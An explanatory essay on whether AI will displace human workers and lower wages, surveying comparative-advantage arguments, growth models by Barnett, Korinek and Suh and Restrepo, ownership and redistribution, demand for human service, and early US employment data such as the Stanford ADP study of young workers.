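He also has three practical objections, based on how real jobs differ from entries in a table. One is that quality matters. Nobody will want a human surgeon if AI surgeons have a higher success rate, or a human van driver if AI drives more safely. A reader answered that worse work can still sell if it is cheap enough. That is true of typing, where mistakes waste only some paper, but not of work that puts a patient at risk or uses a valuable resource. The doctor in Smith's example needs a consulting room. If AI doctors make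 such good use of rooms that the rent rises to $300 an hour, her $200 appointment won't cover it, even if she works for nothing.

Newman also objects that hiring people takes effort. Someone has to find the worker, agree a price and explain the job, and an AI system might finish the work in less time than the explanation takes. Cutting the wage doesn't reduce that effort. Finally, the tasks in which people have the advantage may change faster than people can retrain. Smith worries about this as well. He imagines AI taking over medicine, which then becomes a human job again ten years later, after the medical schools have withered away.

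Newman and Smith then discussed the matter by email, and Newman published the exchange in *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked Smith to imagine a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth. He argued that the overlord would put every spare resource into making more AI. A farm robot could clear land for a chip factory, a field could hold solar panels, and the electricity that lights homes could power construction. Employing people might make sense on any given day, while the supply of compute was fixed, but over a few years the overlord would gain more by ceasing to feed them and using the resources to build more AI.

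Smith replied that this resembled the classroom case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. Economists call even that outcome Pareto optimal, because nobody could become better off without making the owner worse off. Smith said he didn't know whether firms could always turn more resources into more compute, and that it depended on the technology. Newman also asked about Rock's law, and Smith agreed that if the newest kind of factory became too expensive to build, firms would simply keep building the previous kind.

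By the end of their correspondence, Smith and Newman agreed on most points. There should be plenty of work if a natural limit stops people from putting ever more resources into AI, or if a legal limit does, such as a cap on the energy that goes to data centres. Alternatively, governments could share out the wealth, in which case people might not have jobs but wouldn't need them. Without any of these, a large part of the population could fall into poverty, though Smith added that this could happen only if AI replaces the full range of human skills. Newman said he didn't expect a serious natural limit, and the emails give no reason to expect one.

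Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, argues that AI also competes with workers for investment. A 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and, once running, employs between 50 and 150 people. The average American worker has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets to work with, so the same money invested elsewhere would equip more than 10,000 workers. Krugman thinks the evidence so far shows that data centres are taking the place of other investment. He says he is following Ricardo, in whose example an employer who builds a machine has less left to spend on workers. The comparison is rough, since it sets an average worker against one project and leaves out the people who build the campus and its chips. But the loss to workers it describes could happen well before AI is better than they are at everything.

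### What happened to the horses

Pessimists often point out that horses had a comparative advantage too. In the early 1980s, the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might replace workers as tractors had replaced horses. According to Our World in Data, the number of horses has fallen since 1890 by about 40 per cent worldwide and about 90 per cent in Europe.

For most of the nineteenth century, the demand for horses resembled the optimists' account of human labour. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways completely took over some of the work horses did, while new tasks for horses appeared elsewhere. The total amount of work for horses was not fixed, just as it is not fixed for humans. The internal combustion engine was different because it could replace horses in nearly everything, and demand for them collapsed in the first half of the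 twentieth century. People at the time did not foresee this, and a tractor company's 1915 sales booklet assured farmers that some horses would always be needed for "the light jobs".

Smith explains the collapse by the cost of keeping a horse. City land for stables and the time of the people who looked after the animals had become expensive, even though feed was getting cheaper. Once motor vehicles existed, owners could put the land and the time to better use, and they sent the horses to the glue factory. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that work wasn't worth enough to cover the cost of their stables. This is the same case as Betty's field, and Smith calls it the scariest limit on his argument.

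Maxwell Tabarrok, another economics blogger, replies in *What About The Horses?* (2025) to critics such as Matthew Barnett, who accept that human labour would keep some value but argue that it might be worth less than it costs to keep a person alive. Tabarrok gives three reasons why he thinks the comparison between people and horses fails.

His first point is that engines were close to being perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. He calls two things perfect substitutes if one replaces the other at the same rate in every task. An engine was roughly a hundred times better than a horse at everything a horse did, but one AI system might do the work of a thousand software engineers and only two economists. Even people aren't perfect substitutes for each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily employers switch between two kinds of worker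 when their relative pay changes. It is just under 2 for workers with and without a college degree, and would be infinite for perfect substitutes.

Hendrickson's inequality shows how much this helps. If a unit of compute can replace a thousand programmers but only two economists, a programmer can earn at most a thousandth of its price and an economist at most half. Becoming economists would therefore raise programmers' maximum pay five hundredfold, if they could all make the switch and there were enough demand for economics. Yet half the price of compute is very little if compute is nearly free. Unevenness gives people a better job to move to, but the price of compute still limits their pay. Tabarrok in effect concedes this when he says that more AI increases the amount a person can produce, but the price of the product may fall by more.

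So he relies on his other two reasons. Technology and capital make workers more productive, which is why farmers earn a decent living even though food has become cheap. Horses gained nothing from the tractor because they can't drive one. This is right about the past, but farmers gain from the tractor because it needs a driver, and an AI system that could do every task could drive it too. In Smith's imagined future, people would be in the horse's position unless they cost so much less than the AI driver that farms still hired them.

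Tabarrok's remaining reason, the most persuasive, is that people own the AI systems and will spend what they earn from them on things that other people provide. Google made research far quicker, but people spend most of the money this saved on other things, such as health care and tipping waiters. The owners of tractors had no comparable wish to spend their profits on the services of horses. If a customer wants a human waiter, singer or priest, AI's output in that task is zero by the customer's standard, so AI places no upper limit on the wage. But this argument no longer relies on comparative advantage, because people would have an absolute advantage in being human. Their pay would depend on how much customers wanted a human and how many other people were competing for the work. Many horses are still kept at racecourses and riding schools for the same reason, because customers there want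 horses. Tabarrok would prefer human work to keep its value without depending on such tastes.

He also describes two scenarios that would prove him wrong. In the worst one, fairly expensive robots with roughly human abilities would take many jobs without adding much to growth. In the other, people would spend most of their lives in virtual reality, where only AI could make the status goods they wanted. He considers both possible but unlikely.

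The economist Brian Albrecht makes a related complaint in *You are not a horse*, arguing that "AI can do what humans do, therefore humans become obsolete" leaves out several steps. He agrees that if AI were a perfect substitute for labour, any cost advantage would lead firms to use AI alone, but he objects to assuming that it will become one. This is a fair warning against concluding directly from today's AI that humans will become obsolete. It doesn't rescue Smith's argument, because the wage limit requires only that AI can do each task at some rate, and Smith grants that from the start.

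### The exchange over David Oks's essay

The argument resumed in February 2026, when the writer David Oks published *Why I'm not worried about AI job loss*. Oks also appeals to comparative advantage but uses the term slightly differently, asking whether a person and an AI system together produce more than the AI alone. At present they often do, because people know things about their firms and customers that the AI doesn't. He adds that real organisations have many bottlenecks, so even a very capable system is held up by the slowest person in the chain, and that demand for many things will rise a lot as they become cheaper.

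Oks's argument is really that people complement AI, which is easier to defend than Smith's claim because it doesn't require AI to be better at everything. But it is a weak guarantee of good jobs, since a worker who adds only ten cents an hour to output would pass Oks's test.

The fullest reply came a day later from claywren, a user of the forum LessWrong. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* accepts much of what Oks says about production but denies that it supports his conclusion that ordinary people needn't worry. Comparative advantage implies that some human labour will be worth something, but it doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will own the systems that earn the profits.

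On bottlenecks, claywren thinks Oks is right for now and calls this the strongest part of his essay. Based on their own modelling, claywren judges the argument strong for 2026 to 2029 but considerably weaker for 2030 to 2034. Awkward software and office politics slow AI down in old firms, but a new firm built around AI would have neither and could take their customers. The forecast depends on how quickly such firms can grow, which nobody yet knows, but Oks's argument does seem to be mainly about existing firms.

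They also disagree about demand. Oks's main example is software, which people seem to want in almost unlimited amounts. Claywren doubts that the same is true of tax returns or legal document review. Even where demand grows, employment may not grow with it. The American film and video industry employs about 430,000 people. If one person with an idea can produce an advertisement that used to need a director, an editor and a sound designer, Americans may watch far more video while far fewer people are employed to make it. The opposite happened with radiologists after hospitals gave up X-ray film, because each additional scan still needed a radiologist to read it. Oks's argument depends on additional output continuing to require additional human work in most jobs.

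One commenter complained that claywren, and possibly Oks, had misunderstood comparative advantage, since it would hold even if AI beat everyone at everything. Another answered that opportunity cost falls to zero when people can copy AI systems almost endlessly, because the owner can double the number of systems instead of choosing between two jobs. Opportunity cost wouldn't fall all the way to zero, since copies still need chips and power. But the reply is still a serious challenge to the example of Marc's secretary, whose job depends on Marc's time being limited. Smith and Newman had reached the same disagreement about the supply of compute two years earlier.

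### Smith's clarification

Smith reposted his essay in the first half of 2026 with a new introduction. The essay had claimed that plentiful, well-paid jobs for people were possible no matter how good AI gets, and that they might survive if something limited the total amount of AI without limiting people. He said most readers had taken him to mean that people will definitely have such jobs. He now gives two examples of a suitable limit, a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy, land and other resources that data centres may use. In his view, both amount to restricting data centres. He thinks the economic danger is less that AI will take all the jobs than that it will take the land and energy people need. He therefore invites readers to treat the essay as a case for limiting data centres by law, though perhaps less strictly than the hard cap Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

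This is a fair account of the original, which has a section explaining that "possible" doesn't mean "guaranteed". But it seems to conflict with the update on cheap compute that Smith reprinted underneath. If no amount of compute could ever matter, people would not need a limit on data centres to protect them. Both passages can be true only if the update means that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, while the introduction is about whether that work will pay.

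A cap on data centres could help workers in two ways. It would leave more energy and land for growing food and heating homes, a protection the horses lacked. It would also raise the limit on wages by making compute scarcer. The second effect is less dependable. If Congress capped data centres' electricity use and chips then became twice as energy-efficient, the supply of compute could double under the same cap. To keep the doctor's pay up, the law would have to keep compute expensive, so patients would pay more for AI medicine and the owners of the permitted data centres would collect the difference. Another option, which Smith suggested to Newman, is to nationalise natural resources and pay the proceeds to the public, as Alaska does through its Permanent Fund. That would give people an income from AI's demand for energy and land without making AI scarce, but it would not support their wages.

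Smith's more recent writing on jobs doesn't use the argument from comparative advantage. *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (Smith, September 2026) argues from the state of the American labour market and from Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea of new tasks. Smith says that software engineers now write less code and spend more time deciding what AI should write and checking the result. Firms still need people for these tasks, so this example doesn't show what would happen to pay if AI did everything better. For a formal treatment of that case, his 2024 post refers readers to Korinek and Suh. In their model, wages can fall abruptly when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

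## Models in which machines can do all work

Smith's example of the doctor takes the price of compute as given, so it can't show what people would earn once machines can do all the other work. Working that out requires a model of the whole economy. Three such models, published in 2024 and 2025, assume that AI can or eventually will do every task, but their conclusions about wages differ.

### Extra workers on the same land

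Matthew Barnett, one of the critics Tabarrok was answering, set out the simplest of the three in a 2025 post for the research group Epoch AI. He uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for how output depends on the inputs to production. Barnett leaves the exponents as letters. With invented but reasonable numbers in their place, the formula is

*Y = A · L^0.6 · K^0.3 · W^0.1*

where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The wage, as the marginal product of labour, is the derivative of output with respect to *L*:

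*wage = 0.6 · A · L^−0.4 · K^0.3 · W^0.1*

The minus sign means that extra workers lower the wage, because each has less capital and land to work with. Barnett counts AGI as labour, since by definition it can replace a person in any task. Adding a million AI workers therefore has the same effect on wages as adding a million human workers.

If AI makes the workforce ten times as large while capital and land stay the same, the wage drops to 10^−0.4 of its old level, a fall of about 60 per cent. Barnett thinks something like this could happen at first, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But he calls this version of the argument imprecise, since AI workers could also build railways. If capital grows tenfold as well, the wage drops to 10^−0.1, a fall of about 21 per cent. This smaller fall is due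 entirely to the fixed supply of land, and the wage wouldn't change if land could grow tenfold too.

A 26 per cent rise in *A* would cancel the 21 per cent fall. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, that rise takes 23 years, so wages don't fall as long as AI workers and capital take at least 23 years to grow tenfold. If AI workers and capital double every two years, they grow tenfold in under seven years, and technology has to improve by about 3.5 per cent a year to stop wages from falling. Barnett thinks technology may well improve that fast for many years, because AI systems could also do research.

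He doesn't think this can last. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so technology must stop improving at some point. After that, AI workers and capital could still multiply while the amount of land stayed fixed. Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations pushed wages down to subsistence in much the same way. Wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because hunger reduced the number of workers. Hunger wouldn't limit the number of AI workers. If the energy to run one costs less than keeping a person alive, owners will keep adding them even after wages are too low for people to live on.

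With the exponents above, a shortage of land would take a very long time to make wages collapse. Each tenfold increase in AI workers and capital cuts the wage by 21 per cent, so a 90 per cent cut needs ten such increases, or ten billion times as much of both. With an exponent of 0.3 for land, about 2,000 times as much would be enough. If capital doesn't grow, a 90 per cent cut needs only about 300 times as many AI workers. Any collapse in the next few decades would therefore probably come from a shortage of capital, such as factories and power lines, rather than land.

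Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The model contains no dates, so these odds are his own guesses. He would put the first higher if he didn't expect technology to keep complementing human labour for a while. He also allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them. The odds cover only wages, and he thinks people could live comfortably on investments, welfare payments and charity. He is broadly optimistic, though he doesn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

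AI is a machine, but whether a model counts it as labour or as capital (*K*) greatly affects what the model predicts for wages. If AI is capital, a tenfold increase roughly doubles the wage. Most earlier machines were capital in this sense because they needed people to run them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* describes AI as a mixture that works like labour but that its owners can accumulate like capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) covers intermediate cases by varying the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI. AI raises wages in its model if the elasticity is below about 3, and lowers labour's share if it is above 1, so between 1 and 3 wages rise while labour's share falls. Barnett's AGI is a perfect substitute for people, which means the elasticity is infinite.

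### When the human tasks run out

In Barnett's model, AI can do everything from the start, while Korinek and Suh model the approach to that point. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, planning slides and reading students' faces. They rank these tasks by complexity, meaning the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. That level rises steadily as computing improves. Production requires some of every task, so a surplus of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

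New tasks, the source of much of Acemoglu and Restrepo's hope for workers, offer less protection here, because Korinek and Suh regard them as new combinations of old atomistic tasks. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before AI. A new job is safe from machines only if it includes an atomistic task they can't yet do.

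As in Acemoglu's model, automation raises the value of the tasks that only people can do but leaves workers fewer of them. Putting ten units of capital per worker into Korinek and Suh's formula, with the elasticity between tasks that they use in their simulations, gives these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
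| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The wage more than quadruples and then loses almost all of that gain, even though only people can do the last tenth of the tasks. Once machines can do more than 91 per cent of the tasks, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can usefully employ. Some of them do automated work alongside the machines, and an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital. This threshold is higher if there is more capital per worker. With one unit per worker, it is 50 per cent.

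Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If owners could add capital instantly, wages would rise until machines took over the last task, and then collapse at once. With ordinary saving, wages collapse sooner. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years and over five, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the 20-year version, wages grow slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the five-year version, they collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh's starting figures imply that wages end about 64 per cent lower than they began, unless technology also improves. If AI speeds up research enough, wages can start growing again after the collapse.

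Wages never collapse if some tasks always remain too complex for machines and automation is slow enough. When machines take over about 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, output and wages both grow by roughly 2 per cent a year, much as they did over the past century. With Korinek and Suh's figures, faster automation raises wage growth up to a rate of 9 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. Above that rate, wage growth slows, reaching zero at 18 per cent. These limits assume, generously, that once machines do nearly everything, capital produces half its own value in output each year. If it produced 30 per cent, the limits would be 4 and 8 per cent.

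The assumption that human tasks never run out is harder to defend than the assumption about the speed of automation. Korinek and Suh point out that a human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests that there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and that machines would eventually reach it. An endless supply of human tasks would then have to come from law or custom, for example if societies insisted on human priests, judges and lawmakers. In another of their simulations, machines quickly take over most tasks and then advance slowly through the rest. Wages collapse and start to recover only around the ninth year, when capital has caught up with automation.

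The United States may still be on the rising side of this curve. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of American income fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower the share again but raise the average wage. Wages in some sectors could still fall. A rising average wage also would not show how near the peak is, and in the table the wage falls much faster than it rose.

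### Wages tied to compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about wages and a harsher one about labour's share. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any work a person can, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. If the supply of this work stopped growing, either growth would stop or the work would become exorbitantly expensive. The economy can grow without any increase in supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

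In the long run, machines do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If people alone did one kind, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy, so owners would eventually put compute into it. This seems to contradict Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines should specialise and trade. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently, because the compute has better uses.

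A worker in this economy earns the value of the compute needed to replace her. If ten units of compute can do her job, and each unit adds $5,000 a year to output wherever its owner uses it, she earns $50,000 a year. Someone doing supplementary work that firms haven't automated earns less than it would cost to replace her, because otherwise firms would already have automated the job.

If the economy has 100 such workers and 1,000 units of compute, the workers and the owners of compute each earn a total of $5 million a year. When compute grows to 99,000 units, its owners earn $495 million. The workers still earn $5 million, so labour's share of income has fallen from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Restrepo thinks the share will fall much further. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, while the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54.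 All human brains together would add at most about 10^28.

Cheaper compute could leave the doctor unable to afford food, but this can't happen to workers in Restrepo's basic model, because compute there can produce everything, including food. Each extra unit of compute adds the same amount of output, so the price of compute in terms of goods stops falling. Better software doesn't necessarily hurt workers either. If AI comes to need half as much compute for every task, the worker replaces five units instead of ten, but each unit produces twice as much, so she still earns $50,000. She loses only if AI improves faster at her work than at other work.

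Restrepo concludes that workers as a group don't end up poorer than before AGI. His proof imagines moving a small part of the workforce to a zone without AGI, where they work as people did before and produce as much as they used to earn. If wages outside the zone were lower than that, moving people there would raise the economy's output. But a competitive market already uses everyone efficiently, so no such gain is possible, and total wages must be at least as high as before. Because the proof covers only the total, a person's pay could still fall sharply if their rare skill became easy to copy.

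The economy "before AGI" in this proof has no automation. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that it isn't clear workers would gain from that starting point. In the earlier table, the wage under full automation equals the wage under none, which is all that Restrepo's proof requires, but that wage is less than a quarter of the wage when machines can do 70 per cent of tasks. His result is therefore compatible with a collapse in wages from today's level. Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of people's work.

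Some groups can lose even if AI never learns to do everything. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups: those AI can replace, such as customer-service staff and routine programmers; those who build AI; and everyone else, such as doctors and teachers. In the model, as AI improves, the pay of replaceable workers falls while the economy grows. The builders' pay grows faster than GDP, and everyone else's grows in line with it. The gains are large enough for a government to make up the replaceable workers' losses by taxing the builders, but those workers still lose if it doesn't.

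### Land, energy and minerals

The people in Restrepo's zone without AGI would need land and energy, and the owners of AI could outbid them for both, just as Adam outbid Betty for the field she rented. Restrepo admits that his proof works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. He replies that AI would also help increase the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and land rents together would still be at least as high as before, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of society as a whole, but a tenant could lose her wages and receive none of the rent.

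Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their most hopeful simulation, in which wages otherwise rise forever. If the resource receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. Each new machine adds less to output because the resource is fixed, so owners eventually stop investing and automation overtakes the accumulation of capital. This simulation leaves out improvements in technology, which could offset the shortage, as a 26 per cent rise in *A* did in Barnett's formula. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate, but they don't combine them in one model.

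Land need not become more expensive just because machines make other things cheap. Song (2026) argues in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* that the rent on land depends on people's total spending on automated goods. If AI halves the price of films and people watch one and a half times as many, they spend a quarter less on films and can bid more for houses. If they watch three times as many, they have less left to bid, and rents fall. This is a fair correction, but Song relied heavily on AI tools to write the paper and says someone must still check its proofs by hand. The paper also doesn't address Barnett's worry that computers could take land from farms, because machines in Song's model use no land.

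### How fast machines take over

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to AGI. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worth the cost. Workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and progress in software is the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as software can do it. Employment in that task drops overnight, and a group of workers' pay falls suddenly when software takes over the last task they can do. Plentiful compute would therefore make the transition harder on workers.

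Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two and think the process could be slow. They note that microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. They also cite a study of computer vision which estimates that people would remain cheaper than machines in some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Aghion and Bunel estimate that the same rate of decline would make AI profitable in most exposed tasks within a decade, so the share of tasks that are slow to automate may be small.

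Another part of their evidence is out of date. In October 2025, the best AI system scored 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, compared with a human average of 62 per cent. They took this gap as a sign that matching people on such tasks might need vastly more compute and could greatly delay AGI. The top scores have since passed the human average. Such a large jump in about a year fits Restrepo's sudden path better than his gradual one, provided there are enough chips to put the new abilities to use.

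Falling wages might also slow automation down, because part of the money invested in it comes from workers' savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* defines "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough to pay for further automation without workers' savings. Breakaway can occur even if the latest round of automation lowers total output, as long as it shifts enough income to the owners.

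A government could deliberately hold back automation. Korinek and Suh model this from the fourteenth year of their 20-year scenario and find that wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. By then, a small share of that potential output would be worth more than everything the slower economy produces, so workers would be better off allowing automation and receiving a share of the output, if they could rely on getting it.

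### Who owns the machines

Low wages make people poor only if they have no other income. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a single household represents everybody and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse, its income from machines more than makes up for the loss. In Barnett's formula, with the exponents used above, labour's share of income is still 60 per cent after AI makes the workforce ten times as large. But nine-tenths of that labour is AI, so people earn 6 per cent of national income in wages and the owners of the AI workers collect 54 per cent.

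Ownership is very unequal. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. If income moves from wages to shareholders, inequality rises even if nobody buys or sells shares. They conclude that only policies aimed at capital will work for long, such as giving everyone a stake in it or funding a basic income by taxing it. A tax on wages would raise less and less as labour's share of income shrank. Countries that import their AI have the further problem that the income from it goes abroad.

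Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing its earnings. Thompson and colleagues think people may well need some kind of redistribution. They warn that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer earn their marginal product. Barnett's optimism about welfare payments depends on nobody with that much power blocking them. Jackson and Kanik show that a monopolist would charge more for AI than competing companies would, so fewer firms would use it and replaceable workers would lose less, but there would be less to share. In the early years, a tax on the monopolist's profits would not raise enough to compensate those workers.

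### Customers who want a person

All these results would change if customers insisted on human service, as Tabarrok expects many to do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects such service to become a large part of the economy. It argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on status and on things with proof of human origin. Teaching and mentoring may also pay well, because people enjoy helping others to learn.

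Restrepo doubts that people will insist on human service however good machines become. He imagines an AI system that matches the best therapists in the world, is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and never tires. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better doctor because it wasn't human. He thinks enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so a preference for human service only increases the compute needed to replace the worker. This argument is persuasive where customers want a result, such as a cure, but much less so for sport, the example that Thompson and colleagues give, because spectators come to watch people struggle and win.

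Korinek and Suh call jobs that societies keep for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after machines can do all work. They mention two ways such jobs might disappear. If AI judges became clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify keeping the human ones. Robots might also become so lifelike that customers couldn't tell them from people, and a robot priest, for example, could even make occasional mistakes on purpose to seem human.

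Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested whether people will pay more for something because a person designed it. Their 1,025 participants designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent, bought games, or did both. An AI system also designed games by itself, from a single prompt, without testing them. In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for about a minute and 37 cents to play a person's. Games by professional designers also sold for less than the AI's, though by a smaller margin.

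The researchers told some buyers who had designed each game and left others to guess. Across the studies, buyers who weren't told offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones, and those who were told offered 6.0 cents more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Buyers who had to guess couldn't tell which games were the AI's, so they weren't favouring human designers. This is good evidence against a general preference for human-made products, at least for cheap digital ones, but it doesn't show how people would choose between a human nurse and a machine.

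*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes work that customers value because a responsible person has chosen to be there with them from handmade goods such as pottery and tailored suits. It warns that conflating the two leads people to expect a broad premium for human work. Handmade goods are easier to fake. The games are more like handmade goods than like nursing, although buyers showed no preference even when they knew the games' true origin.

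*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey, offers a hint that personal care is different. The median participant would pay $8.99 a month for AI help at work, $5 for help with physical health and only $2 for emotional support. People may want comfort from a human being, or they may think that chatbots already provide it for free. The survey doesn't show what they would pay a person for it.

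Customers' preference for human workers wouldn't have to be very strong to support wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. Machines then take over everything except services in which customers insist on people, and output grows to 1,000. If customers spend 6 per cent of their income on those services, total wages are still 60. At 10 per cent, wages rise to 100, and at 3 per cent they fall to 30. If the percentage stays constant while the economy keeps growing, wages grow with it, and labour's share of income stays above zero, whereas in Restrepo's model it falls to zero. But the whole workforce would have to earn its living from these services, and customers would have to keep preferring people as the machines improved.

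## Employment data since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have about four years of data on what happens to jobs when AI can do some of their tasks. Overall American employment has held up well, but employment among people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most tasks. Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

### How economists measure exposure

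Payroll records show how many people a firm employs, but not why it didn't hire more. Most researchers therefore rank occupations by their exposure to AI and check whether employment has grown more slowly in the exposed ones. They usually start with O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues, whose scores Acemoglu also used, rated how far language models could do or speed up each task. Put simply, if a model could do or speed up six of an occupation's ten tasks, the occupation would score about 0.6. Researchers then often sort occupations into fifths, from least to most exposed.

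This kind of score describes what AI could do and doesn't distinguish a substitute from a complement. Anthropic's index of how people use Claude helps with both problems. It matches people's requests to O*NET tasks and estimates how often Claude does the task for them and how often it helps them do it themselves. Asking for a finished sales report would count as the first kind, and asking for comments on a draft as the second. But the index covers only one company's product, whose users may not be typical.

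Other researchers look for AI's effects more directly, by asking workers whether they use it, tracking what firms spend on it, or counting layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims. Claims reveal layoffs quickly, but graduates who never found a first job usually can't file them, so this method would miss a fall in hiring.

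### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees.

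Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had at the start, they had about 89 at the end, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest. The study's headline figure is this 19 per cent gap, which is easy to misread as the share of jobs that disappeared. The gap also counts some people twice, because a graduate who gives up on programming and takes a less exposed job lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other.

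Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed fifths. Employment across all ages rose by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth and 6 per cent in the whole sample, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses.

Earlier versions of the study gave figures of 13 and then 16 per cent, which aren't comparable with the 19 per cent figure. They came from a statistical model that compared workers within the same firm, to allow for the possibility that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for firms that were doing badly. The new measure compares totals, and by that measure the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent eleven months later. The within-firm estimates still show a gap in the same direction, but they were sensitive to improvements in how the researchers process the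 data. The new headline figure is easier to understand, but it doesn't account for differences in how well firms were doing.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much as it did for young workers in the least exposed occupations. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

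In occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, employment of the young has fallen, and the effect fades with age. Where they mostly use it as a helper, employment has been flat or has risen. This pattern is the best evidence that AI is involved, because most rival explanations don't predict it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge.

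### Other causes of the same pattern

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing costs more, firms put off expanding, and the easiest way to do that is to hire fewer new workers. If occupations exposed to AI are common in firms that rely on cheap borrowing, young people in those occupations would have fallen behind even without AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Curto-Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think interest rates fit that timing better than AI does.

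Over-hiring could have the same effect. Technology companies hired many people during the pandemic and then cut back, and programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI. Outsourcing and remote work are other possible causes. If people can do work on a computer at home, someone abroad can often do it for less, and a language model can often do it too. Firms may also find it harder to train beginners who are rarely in the office.

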